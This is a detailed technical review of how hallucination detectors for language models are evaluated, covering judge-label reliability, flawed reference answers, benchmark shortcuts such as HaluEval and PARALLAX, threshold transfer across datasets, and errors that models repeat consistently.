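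The standard deviation halves because Ielanskyi and colleagues drew judges at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 sets of verdicts. The average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one draw, whatever the quality of the verdicts. Averaging is still worth doing, since the judging for all their experiments cost about $40.

### How well judges agree with people

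Recent audits mostly report that judges agree with people on about nine answers in ten. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on obscure facts, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same label as human annotators for 90% to 93% of answers, depending on the model that wrote them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.82 and 0.88.

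*ListQA* (2026) compared labels from a judge and from ROUGE with human labels on 3,313 items from model-generated lists. Kappa with the human labels was 0.79 for the judge and 0.74 for ROUGE. Word overlap distorts labels much less when each answer is a short item than when it is a sentence, as one would expect from the F1 formula.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, but nearly all its errors were correct answers marked as wrong. These made up 10.8% of all cases, while wrong answers marked as correct made up 0.9%. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers, and 28% of the answers it rejected were correct. Many of these were accurate but less specific than the reference.

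In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators label 400 answers from five older systems by looking up the facts without seeing the reference, which is a harder test for a judge. A yes-or-no judge based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. If 5% of answers were hallucinations, about four in five of the answers it labelled as hallucinations would be correct.

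This result probably differs from the other audits partly because the people were asked to check different things. If human raters and the judge rely on the same reference answer, a gap in it affects both, so their agreement stays high. Feng and colleagues' annotators could find such gaps because they checked the facts independently.

### Prompts that ask different questions

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* distinguishes two kinds of judge prompt. With a faithfulness prompt, the judge checks whether the reference supports everything in the answer. With a factual-correctness prompt, it checks whether the answer contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. The *Pride and Prejudice* answer fails the first check, because the reference "1813" doesn't mention Jane Austen, but passes the second.

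The researchers collected 900 answers from three small models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions). One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness and a second labelled 300 of them. The kappa between the two was 0.81, and no automatic method came close to that level of agreement. For most combinations of judge and answering model, switching from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the excess of false alarms. The seven judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose results indicate that a more capable judge isn't necessarily less affected by the wrong prompt.

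Ielanskyi and colleagues compared two prompts for a judge model. One was the widely copied prompt from Farquhar and colleagues, which they class as a faithfulness prompt because it asks only whether two answers mean the same thing. The other asks whether the answer is correct. The same judge model could give different verdicts under the two prompts, and changing the randomness of its output had less effect than changing the prompt.

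### Errors in the reference answers

A judge can also follow its prompt and still produce a false label if the reference answer is wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious faults in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most. One question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at" instead of "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". A third asks for a Canadian-born actor, but its accepted answers include several names for the Scottish district of Sutherland.

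More often, the reference is incomplete. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in their source dataset were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. They examined 26 correct answers that the references had missed. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Adding more judges that see only the references to an average wouldn't correct these labels.

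Other judges ignore a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and asked 13 judge models to grade answers strictly by the reference supplied. With random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B dropped by 49 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 points with it. When the replacement matched the judge's existing beliefs, accuracy hardly changed.

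These swaps were often absurd, so the drops overstate how often a judge would reject a real reference. Ignoring a false reference can even make the label more accurate. The greater danger is that a judge rejects a correct reference because of its own mistaken belief. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may not remove this risk, citing GPT-5.2's behaviour when a supplied text conflicted with its knowledge. The small drop for GPT-5 is more reassuring and is more direct evidence about judging. But a judge that follows its references closely will also reproduce their gaps in its labels.

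### Whether a refusal is a hallucination

Papers label refusals, such as "I don't know", in incompatible ways. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, OpenHalDet leaves them out, and *CHORD* (2026), which introduces a detector that compares several models, groups refusals with correct answers.

How refusals are labeled can matter as much as which detector is used. With examples in the prompt, Llama answered 29% of NQ-Open questions correctly, refused 19% and got 52% wrong. Suppose a detector, for which a higher score means a more likely hallucination, has an AUROC of 0.75 on the real answers and scores every refusal above all of them, as a detector based on length might. Its overall AUROC would be about 0.82 if refusals count as hallucinations and 0.45 if they count as correct.

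| Refusals count as | Base rate of hallucinations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 71% | 0.82 |
| Neither (left out) | 64% | 0.75 |
| Correct answers | 52% | 0.45 |

Which of these choices is right depends on what the detector is for. Flagging a refusal is a false alarm if the detector is meant to stop false statements, but useful if it is meant to send unanswered questions to a person. A paper should at least report how many refusals there were and how it handled them.

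Judges can also decline to score an answer, as GPT-6.1 Terra did for 8% to 13% of answers under the ordinary judging prompts in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. Of the answers that earlier versions of their own graders marked "cannot judge", 79% to 89% were correct. Dropping such cases therefore removes mostly correct answers and raises the apparent base rate of incorrect ones.

### From a better ranking to a decision

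The re-scoring experiments show that changing only the labels can change which detector looks best, and that ROUGE-L is a poor choice when answers are full sentences. They produced no consistent winner under better labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy led on Mistral's answers, but perplexity was slightly ahead on Llama's when the prompt contained examples. In the comparison by Ielanskyi and colleagues, semantic entropy did well only in its length-normalised form.

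Feng and colleagues asked which system a developer would deploy under each set of labels. Two models answered questions and stated their confidence. The researchers used exact-match labels, which require the answer to match a reference, to choose between the raw confidence and several recalibrated versions. They compared these by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

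On 141 test answers, the versions chosen with exact-match labels scored 0.239 better than raw confidence under those labels but 0.103 worse under human labels. Exact match had marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong and none of the 26 wrong answers as correct, so its labels favoured versions with low confidence. In a system that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen versions would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the effect was much smaller, at 0.017, and could have been due to chance.

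Even with perfect labels, re-scoring can't show how well a detector would work on different answers. By the judge's labels, hallucination rates in *The Illusion of Progress* ranged from 29% to 82%, far above the 5% that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking in ChatGPT. That paper also used short questions and small models. Its labels record whether an answer is wrong, but many systems need to check whether a supplied document supports the answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that evaluations of uncertainty scores rarely test this directly. A developer can still reasonably use the re-scored results to decide which detectors to try first.

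## Experiments that tested whether benchmarks give the answer away

A benchmark whose labels are all correct can still give misleading scores if its wrong answers differ from its right ones in a way unrelated to correctness. Suppose people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, and that 5% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones are full sentences. A rule that flags every full sentence would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.05) / 2, or about 0.78, without checking any facts. A trained detector may learn this rule, which will fail in deployment because the same model writes both the right and wrong answers there.

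### Where a benchmark's errors come from

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort detection benchmarks by the origin of their errors. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers alter a correct text or ask a model to write a false one. In a semi-natural benchmark, the mistakes are a model's own, but researchers set up conditions to provoke them. In PsiloQA, for example, models answer questions without the text they need. In a natural benchmark, a model does an ordinary task and people look for errors afterwards. Belikova and Rykov consider natural benchmarks the closest to deployment, though their error rates are harder to control. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages in their main semantic entropy tests to get enough mistakes, so those tests are semi-natural by this scheme.

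To build *HaluEval*, a widely used synthetic benchmark, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, background knowledge and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible but false answer. The prompt described four kinds of error, such as misunderstanding the question, and limited the false answer to about five words more than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and picked the more plausible one. The same procedure produced 10,000 hallucinations each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation.

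Allowing five extra words is generous when the right answer may be a single word, such as "Conservative". One question is about which city two skyscrapers are in, and its hallucinated answer is a 13-word sentence placing them in Albany.

These differences didn't help an untrained model much. In the original test, ChatGPT saw one answer at a time, chosen at random from the right and the false one, and judged 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly. Training changes the picture. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector on HaluEval and on two benchmarks with natural errors: the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and TRIVIA+, which they built themselves. They also tested two detectors that had no training on these datasets. The AUROCs were:

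| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Prompted judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

The fine-tuned model's lead over the judge was 0.18 on HaluEval and at most 0.05 on the other two benchmarks. HaluEval has more training examples and shorter passages, which would help any trained detector. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have become a nearly perfect fact-checker on this dataset alone. It more likely learned to recognize how ChatGPT writes false answers on request. SelfCheckGPT's scores varied even more between HaluEval and RAGTruth without any training, so the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

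### PARALLAX and its text-only control

*PARALLAX* is the broadest test of whether benchmarks give the answer away. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. They then ran four of the methods on two of the datasets with eleven other open models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The control measures how similar the words of the hallucinated answer are to those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't use a model's activations or probabilities. The table compares its AUROC with those of three detectors, including DRIFT, a new probe that uses the differences between a model's upper layers.

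| Dataset | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth | n/a | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the prompts for the first four datasets contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Activations could reflect the difference between the two texts rather than the model's uncertainty. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any method that doesn't beat the control by at least 0.05.

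They regard RAGTruth and HaluBench as free of this problem. On HaluBench, the supervised probes SAPLMA and DRIFT scored about 0.91 with the main model and averaged 0.88 over all twelve models. On RAGTruth, they report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They conclude that giveaways explain much of the field's apparent progress, and that most established detectors perform near chance when the giveaways are absent.

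### What the control can see

The control needs the reference answer, which no detector has in a deployed system, since a system that had the answer could show it to the user.

The control's formula also gives one number for each pair of answers. If a correct answer were scored against an identical reference, its similarity would be 1, and nearly every wrong answer would score lower. The AUROC would then be close to 1 on any benchmark, even one without giveaways. The control's 0.69 on TruthfulQA suggests that the actual calculation was different. But any score that uses the reference draws on information that a detector lacks, so 0.98 doesn't show that a detector could do as well from the answer alone.

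HaluEval's original test shows one answer at a time. Studies that keep this format avoid the serious leak that putting both answers in the prompt would create, but their detectors can still learn the difference between ChatGPT's false answers and the original right ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu provide better evidence by running DRIFT on HaluEval a second time, with answers the model wrote itself. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Using the model's own answers removed the leak, but it also replaced ChatGPT's invented answers with the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect, and the new answers needed new labels. So the drop doesn't isolate the leak's effect. The 0.62 is still more relevant to deployers, because a deployed model also writes its own answers.

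### How HaluBench's wrong answers came about

According to *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), about 10,000 of HaluBench's 15,000 items come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets, and half of these have a wrong answer that GPT-4o made by altering the right one when asked how to change it "subtly such that it would be wrong". The other 900 items come from RAGTruth, and the 160 hallucinations among them are the only ones in HaluBench that arose naturally. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead describe HaluBench as a set of freely generated answers labelled by an LLM judge.

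The probes' 0.91 therefore comes mainly from the kind of dataset that *PARALLAX* criticises. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The text control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although a diagram in the same paper shows it as about 0.50. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, while one trained on HaluBench scored 0.522 on RAGTruth. On HaluBench, DRIFT did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set. Either a strong internal signal of falsehood or a simple difference in writing could explain such fast learning.

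Training on altered answers made Ravi and colleagues' own detector, Lynx, better at catching manufactured errors but not natural ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on 2,400 examples, half of them with wrong answers made by the same method. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 86.4% on the reading-comprehension part of HaluBench (DROP) and from 85.0% to 97.5% on the COVID-19 part. On the RAGTruth part, where the errors are natural, it fell from 83.8% to 80.2%, below the 82.2% that approving every answer would have scored. Adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data raised accuracy on that part to 85.8%.

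### Whether chance results on RAGTruth generalise

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) is a much better test of natural errors. It collects responses from six models that answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. Two people checked each of the 17,790 responses and agreed on whether it contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time. They found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the responses.

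Hussain and Kantarcioglu used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, which is not one of the six models that wrote the text. Their detectors therefore measured how Llama processes other models' writing. This matters most for uncertainty scores. If Mistral wrote a summary, Llama's token probabilities measure how predictable the text is to Llama, not how uncertain Mistral was. Belikova and Rykov advise researchers to report such substitutions explicitly and not to treat them as equivalent to access to the original model.

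Probes can still detect hallucinations in text that another model wrote. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the activations of a separate observer model and reports AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838 on RAGTruth summaries, its weakest task. Its results are likely better than Hussain and Kantarcioglu's because it used more training data. It trained on RAGTruth's training split, which has about 15,000 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu sampled 500 responses and trained DRIFT on 400 of them. DRIFT has 49,164 input features, so it can easily fit noise with so few examples.

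The remaining 100 responses are also a small test set, with about 31 hallucinations. With so few, a detector that guesses would usually have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, and one with a true AUROC of 0.65 could score as low as 0.53. Some of the published confidence intervals are narrow enough to suggest that the scores were calculated from all 500 responses, which would roughly halve the margin of error.

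Some of the paper's figures conflict. On RAGTruth, a probe that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and another result was 0.39, so the range of 0.43 to 0.57 doesn't cover every method. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu appears as 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40 in different tables. The chance-level results are best read as a failure of these detectors in this set-up. They don't show that RAGTruth's errors are undetectable, since the prompted judge in Chen and colleagues' test reached 0.825 on RAGTruth's questions.

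### Giveaways in natural benchmarks

A benchmark can give the answer away even when its errors are natural. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 66%. Hallucinations appeared in 69% of business descriptions, compared with about 30% of responses for the other tasks. Based on the counts that Niu and colleagues published, a rule that ignores a response's content and scores it by the average error rate for its task and the model that wrote it would have an AUROC of 0.84. Using only the task's average would give 0.68.

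A trained detector could learn part of this rule, because the task is obvious from the prompt and models have recognisable styles. The rule is useful if a system handles the same mix of models and tasks as the benchmark. If the system uses one model for one task, the rule gives every response the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The radiology filter of Wienholt and colleagues gained accuracy similarly, by rejecting a category of question that the model usually got wrong.

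Such group differences make published scores harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, an untrained detector that combines a model's attention to the source with signs that it is relying on stored knowledge. ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.798 on Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth responses. Over the whole dataset, predicting errors from the task alone would give an AUROC of 0.79 for that model's responses. An AUROC pooled over three tasks therefore can't establish that ReDeEP detects real errors, though it may well do so. The same caution applies to *Grounding Probes* if its summarisation scores pool several models, since predicting errors only from which model wrote each summary would give 0.78.

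### Seven properties and a new benchmark

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a detection benchmark should have. They consider naturally occurring hallucinations and human-verified test labels essential. The other five are long source texts, training labels with realistic mistakes, both contradictions and unsupported additions, answers from several models, and questions from several domains.

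None of the 23 existing benchmarks examined has all seven properties. HaluEval lacks both essential properties, as well as realistic training labels and answers from more than one model. Only five of the benchmarks test answers based on retrieved or long documents, and the answers for two of those are not public. The rarest property is a set of training labels with realistic mistakes, which no benchmark includes ready-made. Such a set would help developers study how bad labels affect training, but it has little to do with whether a test score is trustworthy. RAGTruth has the other six properties, and the rule based on task and model still reaches 0.84 on it.

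TRIVIA+ was designed to have all seven. It contains 3,224 answers, 35% of them with hallucinations, from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model that Chen and colleagues can't name for legal reasons. The source texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those for RAGTruth's questions.

That share is high because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. The models wrote their answers normally, but this selection removed correct answers that closely match the reference. To check for bias, Chen and colleagues compared detectors on answers with scores below 0.01 and answers with scores between 0.01 and 0.1, and found AUROC differences of at most about 0.05. Both groups are below the cut-off, so the comparison can't show how well detectors would do on the excluded answers.

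No detector in the main comparison exceeded an AUROC of 0.80 on TRIVIA+. Hallucination rates again differ widely between groups of questions, from 14% for COVID-19 to 50% for DROP. Scoring each answer only by the dataset its question came from would give an AUROC of 0.66. ReDeEP scored 0.59 to 0.60, although up to 22% of the answers received a default score because ReDeEP needed too much memory to process them.

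Chen and colleagues also report that every detector did worse on long texts. The judge's F1, for example, was 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. But F1 depends on the base rate, and hallucinations made up 40% of the answers based on short texts and 28% of those based on long ones. If the judge's recall stayed at its overall 82% and its false positive rate at about 29%, this difference alone would lower its F1 from 0.73 to 0.64. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is more than the base rate can explain.

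### Which controls a benchmark needs

The most direct way to avoid differences in writing between right and wrong answers is to have the same model write them all under normal conditions and then have people label them. Researchers who have to construct errors can at least make right and wrong answers look alike. *HalluMix* (2025) uses a language model to turn one-word answers into full sentences, which removes one cue if right and wrong answers get the same treatment. But it also creates hallucinated summaries by pairing real summaries with unrelated documents, and a simple check for shared words could probably catch many of those.

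A benchmark should also report baselines that cannot check facts. The most useful is a classifier trained on answers alone, without the question, the source or the reference. Unlike the control in *PARALLAX*, it uses only information a deployed detector would have. A second classifier should use only the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that cues in the questions partly inflated some published results, including those for SAPLMA. Answer length and the average error rate of each task, source and model are also easy baselines to add.

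A detector should beat all of these baselines on held-out answers, both overall and within a single task and model, where group averages can't help it. Training it on one benchmark and testing it on another would expose cues specific to the first.

Shuffling the labels can't replace these controls, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any giveaway. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels and checked that AUROC fell to about 0.5. This check can reveal a fault in the evaluation, but one method with a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval passed it, even though they attribute its score to the leak.

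A detector that passes every control might still rely on a cue that none of the baselines could learn. A text classifier that scores 0.5 rules out only the patterns it can find, and a larger one might find more. Failing a control isn't conclusive either, because a detector with the same AUROC as a text-only classifier may be using different information. Combining the two could show whether the detector adds anything.

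The controls also can't show whether a detector is finding errors or has learned the annotators' rules. RAGTruth counts a true statement as a hallucination if the source doesn't mention it. In the business descriptions, it also counts a claim that a restaurant has no outdoor seating if that field is blank in the data. *Grounding Probes* acknowledges that its probes may have learned such conventions, because its training and test data follow the same ones. A deployer who wants to catch only false statements would then get more false alarms than the benchmark score suggests. Niu and colleagues marked both kinds of case separately, so researchers can rescore a detector without them.

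## Experiments that imitated deployment: new data, altered prompts, longer answers and other models

A detector that beats every text-only baseline may still depend on the questions, prompts and model used to tune it. Bakman and colleagues tested this on 19 detectors based on uncertainty scores, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini as the answering models. They applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, altered the prompts, adapted the detectors to long answers and combined their scores.

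### Thresholds set on one dataset and used on another

Suppose a developer chooses a threshold that catches 80% of the hallucinations in a calibration set. If it catches only 70% of those in live traffic, recall has missed its target by 0.10. Average recall error is the mean size of this miss over all targets:

average recall error = mean of |r* − r|,

where r* is the target recall, r is the recall on the test set, and the targets run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. A threshold that flagged every answer, whatever the target, would have an error of 0.5.

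Bakman and colleagues set each threshold on 500 labelled answers and applied it to 1,000 answers from TriviaQA. The labelled answers came from TriviaQA itself, from Natural Questions or from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are some of the average recall errors:

| Detector | Llama, threshold from TriviaQA | Llama, from Natural Questions | Llama, from maths | GPT-4o-mini, from TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, from maths |
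|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | n/a | n/a |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.200 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.142 |

On Llama's answers, semantic entropy and P(True) did equally well with thresholds set on TriviaQA. With thresholds set on maths problems, semantic entropy's error doubled, while P(True)'s rose sevenfold, to about half the error of flagging every answer. Only four of the 19 detectors kept their error below 0.10 in all these tests: semantic entropy, MARS (which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer) and two versions of Eccentricity (which measures how far apart the sampled answers are).

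Few developers would calibrate a trivia system on maths problems, but they might use Natural Questions, which also consists of short factual questions. Thresholds set on Natural Questions still tripled the error of average token log-probability on Llama's answers.

Changing the dataset didn't always increase error. With GPT-4o-mini, thresholds from maths gave lower error than thresholds from TriviaQA for seven of the 16 detectors tested, and thresholds from Natural Questions did so for ten. Many of these differences are only one or two hundredths and may be noise.

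If a third of the answers are wrong, the 500 calibration answers contain about 167 hallucinations and the 1,000 test answers about 333. Chance alone then produces an average recall error of about 0.03, so most detectors did about as well on Llama's answers as they could have with thresholds from TriviaQA. If only 5% are wrong, the two sets contain just 25 and 50 hallucinations, and chance alone produces an error of about 0.08, which is more than semantic entropy's error after the move from maths to trivia. A developer with a good model could therefore miss the recall target by that much even if the calibration questions matched the traffic perfectly.

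A low average recall error also doesn't mean a detector is useful. A detector that gave every answer a random score would hit its recall targets on any dataset, apart from noise, but it would flag correct answers as often as hallucinations. The measure also penalizes recall below the target and recall above it equally, although the first lets more hallucinations through and the second usually adds false alarms.

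### Chat history, typing errors and prompts that urge confidence

In the prompt experiments, Bakman and colleagues measured how well each detector ranked answers, using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They first put three earlier questions and answers before each test question, either of the same kind or from a different subject. This did little or no harm to any detector except one based on the model's attention patterns. Earlier questions of the same kind even improved how well token-probability scores ranked GPT-4o-mini's answers to maths problems, perhaps because the earlier answers served as examples.

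Typing errors did little harm either. The researchers replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one character in a question, and later two. A model can usually still interpret such a question correctly, so this result isn't surprising.

Instructions that urged the model to sound confident did more damage, lowering PRR on several datasets. With GPT-4o-mini, they hurt the token-probability scores most. Agreement among sampled answers was less affected. The researchers present these instructions as an attack on the detector, but a developer could cause the same problem by accident, since a product's system prompt may well ask for direct answers without hedging.

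These tests covered ranking but not thresholds. If a confident prompt lowered every uncertainty score by the same amount, the ranking and the PRR would stay the same, but a threshold set under the earlier prompt would catch fewer hallucinations. A developer who changes the standing instructions should therefore recheck the threshold even if the detector still ranks answers well.

The chat history was also simpler than a real conversation, because each test question could be understood without it. In a real chat, a user might ask "And when did he die?", and an early mistake about who "he" is would carry over into every sampled answer. The samples could then agree with one another and all be wrong.

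### Long answers split into claims

"Who is George Orwell?" calls for several sentences, some of which may be true and others false. One score for the whole answer can't show which. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split each long answer into separate claims, then split those again because the first pass often left two facts together. They tried three ways of scoring a claim such as "Orwell was born in 1903":

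1. Keep the original question, "Who is George Orwell?", and treat the claim as the answer to it.
2. Have the model write a question that the claim answers, such as "When was Orwell born?", and score the claim as the answer to that.
3. Write the same kind of question, but have the model answer it afresh. If the new answer matches the claim, score the new answer. If not, give the claim the highest possible uncertainty.

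The third method generally worked best and the first worked worst. Under the first, a detector based on agreement compares whole descriptions of Orwell, which can differ greatly without any being wrong, whereas under the third it compares birth dates. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped further.

The detectors were noticeably worse at ranking claims than at ranking TriviaQA answers. They did better on biographies than on a dataset with 38 topics, including chemistry, gaming and geography. The experiment used only 50 questions from each dataset, though each question produced many claims, and an automated fact-checking procedure labelled the claims. Errors in splitting or labelling the claims could therefore explain some of the drop, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of weaker detection.

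The amount of computation is another obstacle. Checking an answer with 20 claims, using five questions per claim and ten samples per question, would require 1,000 extra short answers, on top of the calls that split the text and write the questions. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained for long answers avoid these extra calls, but they need access to the model's internals and labelled training data.

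### Combining several scores

Because detectors often disagree, Bakman and colleagues also combined all of them, using 100 labelled answers to put the scores on a common scale. The table gives the PRR of two combinations and of the best single detector.

| | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | Maths, Llama | Maths, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
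| Average of rescaled scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the researchers converted each score into an estimated probability that the answer was correct, then fitted weights to these probabilities. This combination matched or beat the best single detector in all four settings. Simple averaging helped in only one of the four, although the paper describes it as very effective. It did clearly worse on Llama's maths answers, probably because weak detectors diluted the strong ones. A decision tree fitted to the same 100 answers reached only 0.43 to 0.47.

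Matching the best single detector is useful because a developer doesn't know in advance which detector will be best. But the 100 labelled answers came from the same dataset as the test answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fitted weights would still work if the questions changed from trivia to maths. If the detectors' scores shifted by different amounts, the combination could be less stable than semantic entropy alone. Combining detectors also can't catch an error that all of them miss.

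### Why short factual questions suit agreement methods

A TriviaQA answer usually contains one fact to check, so a single score can describe the whole answer. The reference is often a word or two, which makes it fairly easy to tell whether two sampled answers mean the same thing and whether either is right. Longer answers have neither advantage. Two accurate biographies of Orwell might mention different books, and a method that groups whole answers by meaning would put them in separate groups and give a high uncertainty score.

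Agreement methods also rely on the model's errors varying between samples, so they miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such repeated errors are not rare on short trivia questions.

### Errors that the model repeats

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two models on TriviaQA and on a Chinese set of short factual questions. They looked only at questions for which all the sampled answers had the same meaning, which made semantic entropy zero.

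| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic entropy on them | AUROC of semantic energy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 44.2% | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 24.9% | 0.50 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese | 23.0% | 0.50 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14.1% | 0.50 | 0.658 |

On the Chinese questions, a system that used Qwen and showed only the answers with the lowest possible semantic entropy would still be wrong 44% of the time.

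Ma and colleagues propose an alternative, semantic energy, which uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between tokens' scores but discards their overall level, which may be lower when a model has seen little relevant training data. The method averages the logits over the tokens and samples in a group of answers with the same meaning and treats a low average as a sign of error. When all the sampled answers agreed in meaning, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but not well. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't force logits to carry this information, so the method may work less well on other models.

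These figures give the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the share of wrong answers that the model repeats, which is a different quantity. They asked four models each question three times, drawing on TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions, and counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three answers contained the reference answer. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" three times, but the right answer is football.

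In three of the four models, most hallucinations had at least two matching answers. The share was 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B, 59% to 77% for Qwen2.5 7B and 65% to 77% for LLaDA 8B, but 16% to 30% for Dream 7B. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many passes instead of generating it from left to right.

Disagreement among the three answers separated the varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for repeated errors the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, about chance or worse. Darshan and colleagues note that this contrast is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the same two groups but measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower.

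The exact shares depend on generous definitions of a repeated error. Two matching answers out of three is a much weaker condition than ten out of ten, and the method compared answers by shared words, so it may have matched answers that differed in the one word that mattered. The study also left out errors on questions that the model answered correctly in at least one sample, and those errors are more likely to vary. A stricter definition would probably find fewer repeated errors, but the shares would have to fall a long way before such errors were rare.

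### Detectors trained on one kind of text

A trained detector can carry over both what it learned about errors and the base rate of its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six human-annotated datasets into 6,461 examples covering six tasks, including question answering and translation. It tested seven detectors, some of which mark individual words as hallucinated, but did not include uncertainty scores or probes.

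A detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, flagged far too many words. Its F1 was 0.556 on a set of answers to questions in which 33% of the words were hallucinated, but 0.072 on RAGTruth's answers to questions, where 4% of the words were hallucinated. Flagging every word would score roughly 0.5 on the first set and 0.08 on the second, so the detector did only slightly better than that on the first and no better on the second.

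A detector trained on RAGTruth had the opposite bias. Most summaries in its training data contain few hallucinated words, and it predicted low rates of hallucination on other summaries too. Its F1 was 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries, 0.323 on summaries by newer models and 0.357 on an older set of summaries in which nearly half the words were hallucinated.

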